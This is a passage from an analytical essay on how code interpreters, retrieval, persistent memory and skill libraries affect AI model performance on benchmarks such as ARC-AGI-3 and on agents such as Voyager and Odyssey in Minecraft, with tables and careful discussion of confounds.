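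Some newer models have been scored with and without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. An online summary, also called *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives both scores for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists both scores that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for its own model.

| Model | Problems | Tools allowed | Without (%) | With (%) | Change (points) |
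|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1,000 competition problems | Code | 30.0 | 28.7 | −1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | Same | Code | 24.6 | 27.0 | +2.4 |
| o4-mini | Same | Code | 45.1 | 64.4 | +19.3 |
| GPT-5 | Same | Code | 67.5 | 71.9 | +4.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Same | Code | 24.3 | 25.1 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Same | Code | 45.4 | 45.7 | +0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Same | Code | 28.0 | 40.5 | +12.5 |
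| Qwen3-1.7B | Five competition sets | Code | 32.2 | 29.8 | −2.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Same | Code | 65.0 | 62.6 | −2.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Humanity's Last Exam | Search and code | 56.8 | 64.7 | +7.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | Humanity's Last Exam | Not stated | 42.7 | 60.0 | +17.3 |

The last two rows don't isolate the effect of code. Mythos Preview could search the web, open pages and run programs, and its harness condensed old context so that it could use up to three million tokens. Any of these might account for the extra 7.9 points, though search probably matters a good deal on an exam of expert knowledge. DeepSeek does not say which tools its model had. The code-only pairs all use models from 2025 or earlier, and current models may gain more or less from code.

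### Which models gain most

Average accuracy across the seven models that Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tested rose from 37.8 to 43.3 per cent, with most of the rise coming from two models. Three others showed no clear effect, because a change of one or two points on 1,000 problems could easily be chance.

Stronger models did not consistently gain more. Without tools, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored almost the same, but o4-mini gained 19 points from its interpreter and Gemini hardly any. Claude Opus 4 scored slightly below GPT-4.1-mini without an interpreter and well above it with one. GPT-5 was the best model without tools but gained only 4.4 points, perhaps partly because it had fewer failures left to fix. Each company supplied its own interpreter, so some of the variation may come from the software or from how much each company had trained its model to use it.

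Training made a large difference for the two small Qwen3 models, which used the same interpreter. Prompting them to use Python slightly lowered both scores, though the drop was within the margin of error. Hwang and colleagues then trained them in two stages. The models first imitated 12,200 solutions by a larger model, which began with a short plan and used code for nearly everything else. They then practised on new problems, with a reward for each correct answer. Imitation alone reduced the score of the larger of the two small models to 48.1 per cent. After practice it reached 78.1 per cent, ahead of the 75.2 per cent that a model with 235 billion weights scored without tools. The smaller one finished at 42.8 per cent.

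Some of this improvement may come from practising mathematics. Even so, the results fit Hutchins's point that an artifact is useful only with the knowledge of how to use it. These models could already write Python, but they apparently had not learned to solve competition problems with it.

An interpreter may help an untrained model in ways that its average score doesn't show. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) measured pass@k, which is how many problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. On four sets of problems, a base model that was only prompted to use code did better than the same model in plain text, and when k was large it also beat the versions with further training. So code can enable a model to solve more problems occasionally before it can solve them reliably.

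The same paper found that a model trained with an interpreter did much worse when it could no longer run its code. The drop shows that the gain G is large, but not that S₀ fell during training, despite the resemblance to the pupils who came to depend on a calculator.

### Do models know when to use code?

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues let each model decide whether to run code. Claude Opus 4 did so on 99.8 per cent of the problems and GPT-5 on 73.7 per cent. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer used code on about 50 per cent more problems than the other models. These figures don't measure whether the models chose well. To test that, an experimenter would have to require code in one attempt at a problem and forbid it in another, then check whether the model's own choice gave the better result.

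Some evidence suggests that models rely on code where they should reason. In one example, a model had to find a minimum. Without tools it derived the answer step by step, but with an interpreter it tried many values and reported the smallest it found. The answer was right both times, but the search didn't rule out a smaller value. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call this habit tool-induced myopia. With code available, models made fewer arithmetic errors but more logical errors.

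GPT-5, acting as judge, compared pairs of solutions with correct answers and, on average, slightly preferred those written without tools, choosing them 52.4 per cent of the time. It preferred the solutions written with code for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the two models that gained the most accuracy. Its preference for unaided solutions generally grew with the number of times a model had run code, but the extra runs may not be the cause, because harder problems may call for more code and also be harder to justify fully.

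A model can also rely too little on its interpreter. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to treat code and its results only as helpful hints, the judge preferred the resulting solutions to the model's usual ones with code in 52.7 per cent of comparisons. But accuracy fell from 27.0 to 25.1 per cent, close to the 24.6 per cent the model scored without an interpreter.

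## What do retrieval and persistent memory add?

A code interpreter helps a model with its current task, but the next task starts from the same weights and an empty context window. Retrieval and memory supply information the model would otherwise lack. The harness searches a store of text, often far too large for the context window, and copies the relevant parts into the window.

### Finding text by similarity

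Software usually prepares the store in advance by cutting it into pieces of perhaps a few hundred words. An embedding model, a neural network trained for this purpose, turns each piece into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When the agent makes a query, the embedding model turns it into a vector, and the software copies the pieces with the closest vectors, say five of them, into the context.

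The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a query vector q and the vector d of a stored piece, it is

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|),

where q · d is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |q| and |d| are the lengths of the two vectors. The result is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the query "Why did a customer who bought ten items pay full price?" has the vector (3, 4). A note about discount thresholds has the vector (4, 3), so its score is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A note about refunds has the vector (0, 5) and scores 0.80, and one about the sample database has (4, −3) and scores 0. If there is room for only one note, the agent gets the one about discounts.

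This calculation finds text on a similar subject, whether or not it is true. A current note that the discount starts at ten items and an outdated one that it starts at eleven would have nearly the same vector, so the search might return either. The search can also miss a useful lesson from a task that looks different. An agent fixing a fault in delivery charges might benefit from the note about discount thresholds, but the vector for a query about postage may not be close to the note's.

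A small memory store doesn't need any of this. The shop's agent had one page of notes, and the harness copied the whole page into the model's context. Agents can also search by keyword, which works well for exact names such as pricing.py.

### A library or a notebook

An agent's external store may hold text that people wrote, such as an encyclopaedia or a company's manuals, or notes that the agent made during earlier tasks. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts retrieval that keeps no record of its use with memory that an agent can also write to and that lasts across tasks. An agent that can only retrieve begins its hundredth task with the same resources as its first, unless somebody updates the store, while an agent with persistent memory may also have lessons from the previous ninety-nine.

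An agent that consults a library passes the first of the five tests for a Gregorian user, because it draws on what others have worked out. An agent that only rereads its own notes is closer to the rats that learned a maze by exploring it. But a model that starts with an empty context window does not remember writing the notes, so it reads them much as it would read a stranger's. An engineer can also give the notes to a different model, which then inherits work it did not do.

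In *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort what agents store using terms from psychology. Episodic memory holds records of events, with their circumstances and outcomes. The shop's agent might record that the test for ten items produced 100.00 instead of 95.00, and that changing one comparison sign fixed the error. Semantic memory holds facts that apply beyond a single event, for example that the shop's discounts apply at the threshold number as well as above it. Procedural memory holds ways of doing things, such as starting the sample database before running the tests. It includes the stored programs that researchers call skills.

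### The life of a note

At the end of the discount repair, the agent's context held a file of code, the output of two test runs and much else, nearly all of it useless for later work. The harness may have a rule for what to save, such as asking the model for one lesson after each task, or it may leave the choice to the model. Huang and colleagues report that researchers increasingly use rewards for good results to train models to manage their context, instead of writing the rules by hand.

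Suppose the agent later repairs similar faults in free delivery and loyalty points. It could keep three separate records of events or summarise them as the general fact that every threshold in the shop includes its own number. The general fact takes up less space and might help with a fourth case. But it goes beyond the agent's evidence, because nobody has checked the threshold for free gift-wrapping. Unless the agent keeps the three records or mentions them in the summary, a later reader can't tell how much evidence there was.

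The agent then has to find the note when it is needed, by similarity search or some other means, and keep it accurate. If the shop changes its discount rule, the agent should correct the old note rather than add a new one, because a search would be likely to return both notes, and they would contradict each other.

Deleting notes matters for the same reason, since an obsolete note can take one of the five places from a better one. But no simple rule for deletion is safe. A harness that deletes every note the agent has not used for six months will delete the instructions for the yearly change in tax rates.

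### Passing on the notes from a game

An agent with a memory may do better because of the content of its notes or merely because it processes more text. Hou and colleagues point out that extra computation, such as sampling several answers, can improve the answer to one query but usually leaves the system unchanged afterwards. One way to separate these explanations is to give a model notes it did not write and measure how much work it then does.

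Agno, a company that makes software for building agents, tested Google's Gemini Flash with and without notes written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The test used ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation in which players get no instructions and have to discover the controls, rules and goal by acting. According to Agno's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, Gemini Flash scored 37.33 without the notes and used 195,000 output tokens per game. With the notes, it scored 96.42 and used 65,000.

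Gemini produced only a third as much text, so more computation during play can't explain the improvement. GPT-5.6 had done the work beforehand. This closely fits Gregory's idea of potential intelligence, in which a weaker player needs less kinetic intelligence because a stronger one has already solved part of the problem.

The figures are Agno's own, however, and cover only the public games. Agno warns that the private games are harder and unlike the public ones. Agno's *ARC-AGI Arcade* lists another run in which Gemini 3.7 Flash, with notes from GPT-5.6, scored 88.78. If GPT-5.6 took those notes on the same games that Gemini then played, they could contain the solutions, which would naturally raise Gemini's score. The benefit to GPT-5.6 itself is harder to judge because it had little room to improve. It scored 96.15 in a run without earlier notes, and its runs with them include one at 94.81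 and others at 100.

Knowledge of one game can be useless in another. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-built harness, scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. A harness made for one game is another store of other people's solutions, and this one did not transfer to the second game, though two games are a small sample.

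### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 penalises forgetting heavily because of how it scores each level. Under the rules that The Decoder reported at its launch in March 2026, if a human needs h actions and the model needs a, the model's score is

min(1, (h/a)²).

A model that takes 20 actions where the human took 10 scores 25 per cent, and a model that takes fewer actions than the human gets no extra credit. The human count came from the second-best of ten first-time players, so ordinary people score well below full marks even though they can finish the games. A model that forgets what a button does has to press it again, and each wasted action lowers the score.

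In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's official harness. Its report, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), identifies two likely causes. The harness kept the model's past moves and some brief notes but discarded its private reasoning after every action. It also dropped the oldest messages when the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

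OpenAI then ran the public games with its own settings, which retain the reasoning and replace old conversation with a summary (compaction). The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent. It tested the two changes together, so how much each contributed is unknown.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it excludes provider-specific settings from its official scores to keep the comparison between companies fair. The dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had.

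When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses on its semi-private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness offers every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model chooses what to write in visible notes that it keeps throughout a game. The Provider Adapter uses context management designed by the model's provider, which for Astra means preserving its hidden reasoning between requests and compacting long conversations.

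Astra's visible notes were unusually dense. It invented a shorthand for each game and wrote multi-step plans in it. In one example, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" gave the player's position, what it was carrying and its direction. This is some evidence for the fourth test, because Astra designed the notation for its own use, but ARC Prize did not measure how much the notation helped.

ARC Prize ran each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts:

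| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Gap (points) | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

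Extra computation does not explain this gap either, because the Provider Adapter runs cost less at every level of effort. In the 167 cases where both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort, the Provider Adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. Astra apparently saved work because it did not have to reinterpret the game before each move.

It would still be wrong to credit memory with the whole 37-point gap between the two best scores, because the Standard harness also has a memory, in the form of the notes. The comparison is therefore between two ways of keeping information. Measuring the gain G from memory itself would require a third run in which Astra kept nothing between actions. According to ARC Prize's descriptions, both harnesses also manage information within a game, so the result doesn't show whether an agent improves from one task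 to the next, which is the purpose of external memory.

The harnesses also differ in more than one way. With reasoning effort set to "none", there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the gap is 61.5 points. Something else must matter at that setting, perhaps how the harness handles the rest of the conversation. Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort, possibly because without private reasoning it worked things out in visible text, which it could keep. ARC Prize did not test this explanation.

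Training probably also explains some of the gap. OpenAI says it trains its models with their earlier reasoning available and with long conversations summarised, so Astra had less training in the conditions of the Standard harness. Similarly, a code interpreter did not help the small Qwen3 models until Hwang and colleagues trained them to use it.

The scoring rule can make a modest difference in play look large. Under the launch formula, a model that finished every level with 26 per cent more actions than the human would score about 63 per cent. Astra's 62.7 per cent could reflect that kind of play, or it could reflect a much bigger shortfall, with perfect play on some levels and failure on others.

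ARC Prize compared Astra with humans using the Provider Adapter and a different human baseline, the median number of actions among the people who completed each level. At max effort, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96 per cent of levels. The human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember their thoughts from one move to the next, so the Provider Adapter seems the fairer of the two harnesses for this comparison.

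Astra's score of 99.9 per cent is a poor choice for comparing it with older models that ran in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison between that score and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which TNW had printed itself. With the Standard harness for both, the score rises from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent. That is still a very large improvement, and most of it presumably comes from the model.

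Later scores are higher still but harder to interpret. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. The table has one figure per entry and doesn't name the harness. The 99.95 for GPT-6 must come from the Provider Adapter, while the 7.78 for GPT-5.6 comes from the Standard harness, so the column can't be used to work out how much memory contributes to any model's score.

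### Switching the notes off

A better test of memory across tasks would let an agent learn from a series of tasks, then give it new ones with and without access to what it had stored. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, did this with simulated trading. They combined public price records from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with artificial data with similar patterns. The model and its tools stayed fixed, and only the stored material could change.

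Each agent went through five learning episodes. Before the first and after each one, the researchers froze a copy of its memory and tested it on episodes that the agent could not learn from. They compared the scores with those of a baseline agent that carried nothing over between episodes. They also repeated the tests with the memory switched off to see how much the agent relied on it.

The table below gives the results for four methods as differences in the benchmark's score, where positive figures are better. "Context" supplied recent material without building a lasting memory. The other three methods, reflection, single-evidence memory and consolidated memory, are forms of episodic memory. Single-evidence memory accepts a lesson from one episode, while consolidated memory merges several.

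| Method | Similar new tasks, against baseline | Changed conditions, against baseline | Memory on, against memory off | Adaptation after a rule change, against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | +0.540 | −0.061 | +0.160 | +0.021 |
| Reflection | +0.169 | +0.162 | +0.015 | −0.331 |
| Single-evidence memory | −0.460 | −0.166 | −0.208 | +0.716 |
| Consolidated memory | −0.036 | +0.062 | +0.127 | −0.180 |

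Reflection beat the baseline by about 0.17 on both kinds of new task, but switching its memory off lowered its score by only 0.015. Hardly any of the gain can have come from its stored notes, so comparing reflection only with the baseline would have overstated their benefit. The rest of the gain may be due to chance or to some other feature of the method, such as a longer prompt.

Recent material helped on similar tasks, but the benefit disappeared when the researchers changed how the market data appeared or which opponents were trading. Many of the other methods in the study also performed worse under such changes. Lin and colleagues also found that agents could generate updates to their stored material that would have helped substantially on new tasks, but the updates they selected consistently helped less.

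Trading is hard to learn from notes, because an agent can make money on a bad decision or lose it on a good one. A shop's pricing rules are more stable, and a test can confirm a note about them in seconds. Memory may well help more there than in this experiment.

### How memory fails

The trading agents' difficulties suggest how an agent can learn a false lesson from a single success. An agent that buys after a sudden fall and makes a profit may record that it should always do so. Single-evidence memory is particularly prone to this mistake, and agents using it did worse with their notes than without them, by 0.208.

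Other notes are true when the agent writes them but become false later. Lin and colleagues let agents learn a pattern over three episodes, then reversed it for two. Single-evidence memory had the best average result after the reversal, perhaps because an agent that accepts a rule after one episode also drops an old rule quickly. Reflection and consolidated memory adapted less than the baseline. The averages were not dependable, and the researchers concluded that no method in the study, including those that stored skills, could reliably revise an outdated rule. There may be no setting that suits every case, because caution protects an agent from false lessons but slows its adjustment when the world changes.

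Summaries can lose a detail that a later task needs, because the agent has to choose what to keep before it knows what the next question will be. For example, summarizing the shop's rule as "discount for ten items" leaves unclear whether a customer who buys eleven also gets the discount. Dropping the oldest messages, as the official ARC-AGI-3 harness did, seems worse, because a player often learns what the controls do in the first few moves. OpenAI's results are consistent with this, although they don't isolate the effect of compaction.

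An agent can also find the right note but fail to understand it. In one game, Astra wrote "L8: hub q2 (8↓)", which records the level and how far a mechanism had turned. Astra could use this note while playing, but a different model, or Astra itself a month later with an empty context, might not know what "q2" meant.

Dennett describes people who tie a string round a finger as a reminder and then forget what it was for. GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar problem in the official harness, which kept the model's brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. People at least remember tying the string, and sometimes that brings back the reason. A model that starts with an empty context has no such memory, so an agent's notes need to include the reason for each reminder.

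## How does Voyager write and reuse its own skills?

In *VOYAGER*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built an agent whose memory consists mainly of programs it has written itself. Unlike a note, which helps only a reader who understands it, a program can run even if nobody remembers why each step is there. The agent plays Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up blocks of wood, stone and ore and turn them into tools and other items. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), which covers agents that act in the physical world, traces the skill library back to this game.

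Minecraft has no final goal, but its tools come in a fixed order, known as the technology tree. Players need a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone one to mine iron ore and an iron one to mine diamonds. Voyager used OpenAI's GPT-4 without changing its weights, so it had to store whatever it learned in external memory.

### From a task to a stored skill

Each cycle starts with the automatic curriculum, in which GPT-4 proposes one new task that should not be too hard. If the inventory is empty, for example, the task might be to obtain a log. GPT-4 receives the goal of discovering "as many diverse things as possible", a description of the character's situation, and lists of completed and failed tasks. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, adds background by writing questions about the game and answering them with help from a Minecraft wiki.

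In a second call, GPT-4 writes a JavaScript function for the task. The prompt contains the basic commands for controlling the character, five stored skills that seem relevant, and an instruction to keep the function general because later functions will reuse it.

The harness runs the function in the game and collects two kinds of feedback. The commands report progress, for instance that the character needs two more planks to make a stick, and the interpreter reports errors. In one case, GPT-4 wrote a program to make an "acacia axe", which crashed because the game has no such item. GPT-4 then rewrote it to make a wooden axe from acacia planks.

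After the program runs, another call to GPT-4 acts as a critic. It checks the character's state against the task, decides whether the task succeeded and, if not, suggests what to change. For the task of killing a zombie, it checks the inventory for rotten flesh, which zombies drop. The critic makes mistakes too, and it sometimes failed to accept string as evidence that the character had killed a spider.

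GPT-4 has four rounds to produce a program that the critic accepts. If it doesn't succeed, Voyager lists the task as failed and moves on, though the curriculum may propose it again later. If the critic accepts the program, GPT-3.5 writes a short description of it, and Voyager stores the program in the library under the description's vector.

When Voyager faces a new task, GPT-3.5 first writes a general suggestion for how to do it. The software combines this with any feedback from the game and looks for relevant skills using the kind of similarity search described earlier. In a test of 309 searches, the right skill ranked first 80.2 per cent of the time and in the top five 96.5 per cent of the time.

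### A skill that calls another skill

Voyager turns raw iron into ingots with a skill called smeltFiveRawIron. In plain words, it does this:

```
if there is no furnace in the inventory:
    craftFurnace
find a free space next to the character
place the furnace there
smelt 5 raw iron, using coal as fuel
```

The researchers supplied placing and smelting as basic commands, but craftFurnace is a separate skill. GPT-4 could call it in one line instead of working out again how to get a furnace. Similarly, the skill mineCobblestone calls craftWoodenPickaxe if the character has no pickaxe, then looks for stone and mines eight blocks, the number needed to make a furnace. These programs are a fairly literal example of Gregory's potential intelligence.

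The skills also contain mistakes. GPT-4 was prompted to check that the character has the items it needs, but smeltFiveRawIron doesn't check for iron or coal. Another published skill, craftWoodenPlanks, fails if the character has no logs. The program fetches a log but doesn't check which kind of wood it is, then tries to make planks of an undefined kind.

The critic presumably accepted this program when the character already had a log. The leap-year function that nobody tested on the year 2000 had the same problem. In a library the fault can also spread, because any later skill that calls craftWoodenPlanks inherits it.

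Voyager may sometimes improve its own tools, which is the fourth test for a Gregorian user. The paper labels the smelting skill "V2", so the agent apparently wrote it more than once. However, the experiments did not measure whether rewritten skills were better than the originals.

### Exploring and starting again

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three earlier designs for language-model agents. ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions, Reflexion adds reflection on past mistakes, and AutoGPT splits a large goal into smaller ones. All three were originally designed for text tasks, so the researchers adapted them to Minecraft. They told each one to explore and get as many items as possible, but gave it no curriculum or skill library.

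Each agent played three times, for up to 160 prompting iterations. In each iteration, the model writes a program and the harness runs it. Voyager found 63 different items on average, compared with about 19 for AutoGPT, 5 for Reflexion and 3 for ReAct. It also travelled 2.3 times as far as the others.

The next table gives the average number of iterations each agent needed to make its first tool of each material. ReAct and Reflexion never made any of these tools.

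| Agent | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run in three) |
| Voyager without its library | 7 | 9 | 29 | Never |
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | Never |

The paper's claim that Voyager reached some milestones up to 15.3 times faster comes from dividing 92 by 6 in the first column. AutoGPT's average of 92 iterations has a standard deviation of 72, so the exact ratio means little. The table lists AutoGPT as making iron tools in all three runs, but the published item list from one of its exploration runs contains no tools. This mismatch is unexplained, though the two results may come from different runs.

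The skill library made little difference to the early tools. Without it, Voyager made wood and stone tools about as fast and iron tools somewhat more slowly. Only the version with the library made a diamond tool, but it did so in just one of three runs, so the difference could easily be chance.

The researchers then put the agents in a new world with an empty inventory and gave them four new tasks, each with three attempts of up to 50 iterations. Voyager kept the library from its earlier exploration, and in one condition AutoGPT could use it too. The table shows the average number of iterations in successful attempts.

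| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 19 | 18 | 21 | 18 | 12 of 12 |
| Voyager without its library | 36 | 30 | 27 | 26 | 11 of 12 |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 | 30 | None | 30 | 4 of 12 |
| AutoGPT | None | None | None | None | 0 of 12 |

The library saved Voyager about a third of its iterations, but the gain G in success rate was only 8 percentage points, because Voyager already succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts without it. For AutoGPT, the gain was 33 points. The saving in iterations makes sense because all four tasks need iron at some stage, so a skill like smeltFiveRawIron is useful in each.

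AutoGPT's improvement is the more interesting result for Gregory's theory because AutoGPT wrote none of the skills. *When the World Is the Test Suite* concludes that a library can outlive the agent that built it. But Voyager and AutoGPT both ran on GPT-4 in this experiment, so the skills passed between two harnesses rather than from a strong model to a weak one.

### Which part mattered most?

Wang and colleagues also removed or replaced six parts of Voyager, one at a time, and counted the items it found. The count fell most when they replaced the curriculum with a random choice of the next task from 101 items that Voyager had obtained before. It dropped by 93 per cent, from 63 items to about 4. A random choice can make a diamond sword the next task when the character doesn't yet have any wood.

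Voyager's exploration therefore depended most on the choice of tasks, at least when the alternative was choosing them badly. A fixed, handwritten list of ten tasks also did worse than the automatic curriculum, but that list led step by step to a diamond, so it was unlikely to produce a wide variety of items.

The model that wrote the code had the next largest effect. Voyager found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did. GPT-4 chose the tasks and acted as critic in both versions, so a good curriculum and critic could not make up for poor code.

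Removing the critic cut the count by 73 per cent, more than removing either of the other two kinds of feedback. This was partly because Voyager, without a critic, spent four rounds on every task even if the first program had worked, so it could attempt at most 40 tasks in 160 iterations. It also had no way to judge which programs had succeeded and were worth adding to its library. *SoK* (2026), an overview of agent skills, likewise suggests that having agents write their own skills works best where software can check those skills automatically.

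Voyager also found fewer items without the game's progress messages or without the interpreter's error messages. Without the skill library, it kept pace with the full version at first but tended to level off later. This is consistent with a library helping only once it contains skills worth combining, but three runs of 160 iterations are too short to show how long the benefit lasts.

### Discovery or recall?

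Voyager started with a good deal of help. Mineflayer, a programming interface to the game, let GPT-4 control the character through short commands. One command, mineBlock, finds a given kind of block up to 32 blocks away, walks to it and digs it up. A human player has to do this with a mouse and keyboard. If the character died, it came back nearby with all its items.

GPT-4 also received a text description of its surroundings, including the character's exact coordinates and the names of nearby blocks and animals. *ADAM* (Yu and Lu, 2024) calls such data omniscient because players cannot directly observe it. But Voyager could not see the screen. The curriculum's prompt ruled out building tasks because the critic could not check them, and Voyager built a house only with feedback from people who could see it. *VoyagerVision* (2025) extended the design beyond text.

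GPT-4's training data probably included a great deal about Minecraft. Wang and colleagues say that even GPT-3.5's knowledge of the game was good enough to make the wiki optional. Some of GPT-4's mistakes suggest that it relied on general patterns. For example, it proposed making a copper sword, which did not exist in the game at the time but sounds plausible next to stone, iron and golden ones.

Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Lomekwi*, offer a way to separate the use of a tool from its discovery. They write the probability of succeeding by means of a new tool as

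C × R × E,

where C (curiosity) is the chance of getting hold of the parts, R (recognition) is the chance of building the tool once the agent has them, and E (efficiency) is the chance of success once it has built the tool. They apply the same formula loosely to Voyager, using the task of getting rotten flesh. The character has to meet a zombie, realise that zombies drop the flesh, and kill it. GPT-4 knew about the flesh before it met any zombies, so R was trivial.

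Their own game removes such knowledge by naming every object with a random letter. The player must open about ten locked doors, either by searching for the keys one at a time or by combining the right two objects into a machine that produces the key to any door. Larger models generally won more often, but they did not always build the machine more often. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 built it less than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. This was not necessarily a mistake, since players could win without the machine. But the result suggests that success with familiar tools does not reliably predict whether a model will discover unfamiliar ones.

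Yu and Lu tested how much agents depend on recall in Minecraft by changing the recipes, so that some of what a model had learned from text about the game was false. The agents they used for comparison got no further than raw iron within the step limit, but their own agent, ADAM, still obtained diamonds. ADAM had learned the recipes by experiment, leaving out one item at a time to see whether an action still worked.

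This test was hard for agents that rely on what they have read, because false knowledge can hurt them more than having no knowledge. ADAM could also choose its starting items during its experiments, an advantage ordinary players lack. Even so, the result suggests that much of such agents' success comes from recipes they already know.

Voyager therefore mostly discovered how to get items, rather than which items existed. GPT-4 had probably learned in training that a furnace turns raw iron into ingots, but it still had to find a program that did this with the available commands, with help from the game's feedback and the critic.

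### Odyssey's ready-made library

In *ODYSSEY*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) gave their agents a finished skill library instead of having them write one. It contains 40 basic skills, 18 of them from Voyager, and 183 larger skills that combine the basic ones. *When the World Is the Test Suite* notes that the researchers built the library themselves.

One skill can carry out a long task by calling others. If the character has no iron pickaxe, for example, mineDiamond calls craftIronPickaxe, which calls further skills for whatever else is missing. Thirteen skills are nested in this way. In 120 trials, the library took about six and a half minutes on average to obtain a diamond, and it succeeded within fifteen minutes every time.

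A model using the library proposes a goal, receives a short list of skills that seem relevant and picks one. For this, the researchers used versions of Meta's LLaMA-3 with 8 and 70 billion weights, which they first fine-tuned (trained further) on more than 390,000 questions and answers based on Minecraft wikis. They call the resulting models MineMA-8B and MineMA-70B.

Odyssey is a close test of Gregory's claim about tools such as scissors, because MineMA-8B, the 8-billion-weight model that uses the skill library, is much less capable than the people who made the library. When the researchers took the library away and asked the model to write its own code, it could rarely produce a program that ran. With the library, it collected 37 different items, including a diamond, in one run of 80 model calls.

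Cole and Griffin's objection to amplification also applies here. The library replaced the task of writing a program with the much easier one of choosing a program's name from a list, without making a small model better at programming.

How much a model had to do for itself depended on how much the skills did for it. In a set of eight farming and gathering tasks, the researchers switched off the automatic handling of missing items. To milk a cow, for example, the model had to choose the skill for making a bucket before the skill for milking. Each model had the same library and made five attempts at each task. The totals below add up the results:

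| Model | Successes in 40 attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36 |
| MineMA-70B | 31 |
| MineMA-8B | 24 |
| Qwen2-7B | 11 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 5 |

The same tools helped some users far more than others, as Hutchins's point about artifacts would predict. *Muscle Memory for Agents* (2026) partly explains why. Even when a stored skill runs outside the model, the model still has to select it, combine it with others and call it. The model had to work out the order in which to use the skills, even though the library supplied the steps within each one.

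### What Odyssey leaves uncontrolled

Liu and colleagues report that Odyssey's agent, which uses an 8-billion-weight model, performs comparably to Voyager with GPT-4. They never ran that version of Voyager, because they estimated that each experiment would cost thousands of dollars. They based the claim on a single run in which their agent obtained 37 items, which they judged comparable to GPT-4 Voyager's results. Voyager averaged 63 items in 160 iterations, but it had to write or repair a program in each iteration, while Odyssey's agent only had to choose one.

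They ran Voyager with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5, and their agent explored better than both versions. But Voyager's own results with GPT-3.5 had already shown that it needs a model that writes good code, so a cheaper model puts it at a particular disadvantage.

The fine-tuning makes it harder to credit the library with the agent's success. On thirteen planning tasks, most of which involved preparing to fight monsters, MineMA-8B succeeded in 72 of 104 attempts, or 69 per cent. The original LLaMA-3 model of the same size had the same library but succeeded in only 43 of 104, or 41 per cent. Voyager with GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 24 of 39, or 62 per cent. The small model therefore needed fine-tuning as well as the library to outperform this version of Voyager.

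The choice of tasks may also have favoured the library. The same researchers wrote the skills and designed the benchmark, and they describe its farming tasks as ones that their library can accomplish. An agent that writes its own skills has no guarantee that they will be enough for its tasks, but it can in principle add a skill that nobody thought to provide.

A cleaner experiment would test four versions of the small model, with and without fine-tuning and with and without the library, on tasks someone else chose. Giving GPT-4 the same library would show how much of the gap between a strong model and a weak one the tools can close.

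## Do self-written skills help on later tasks?

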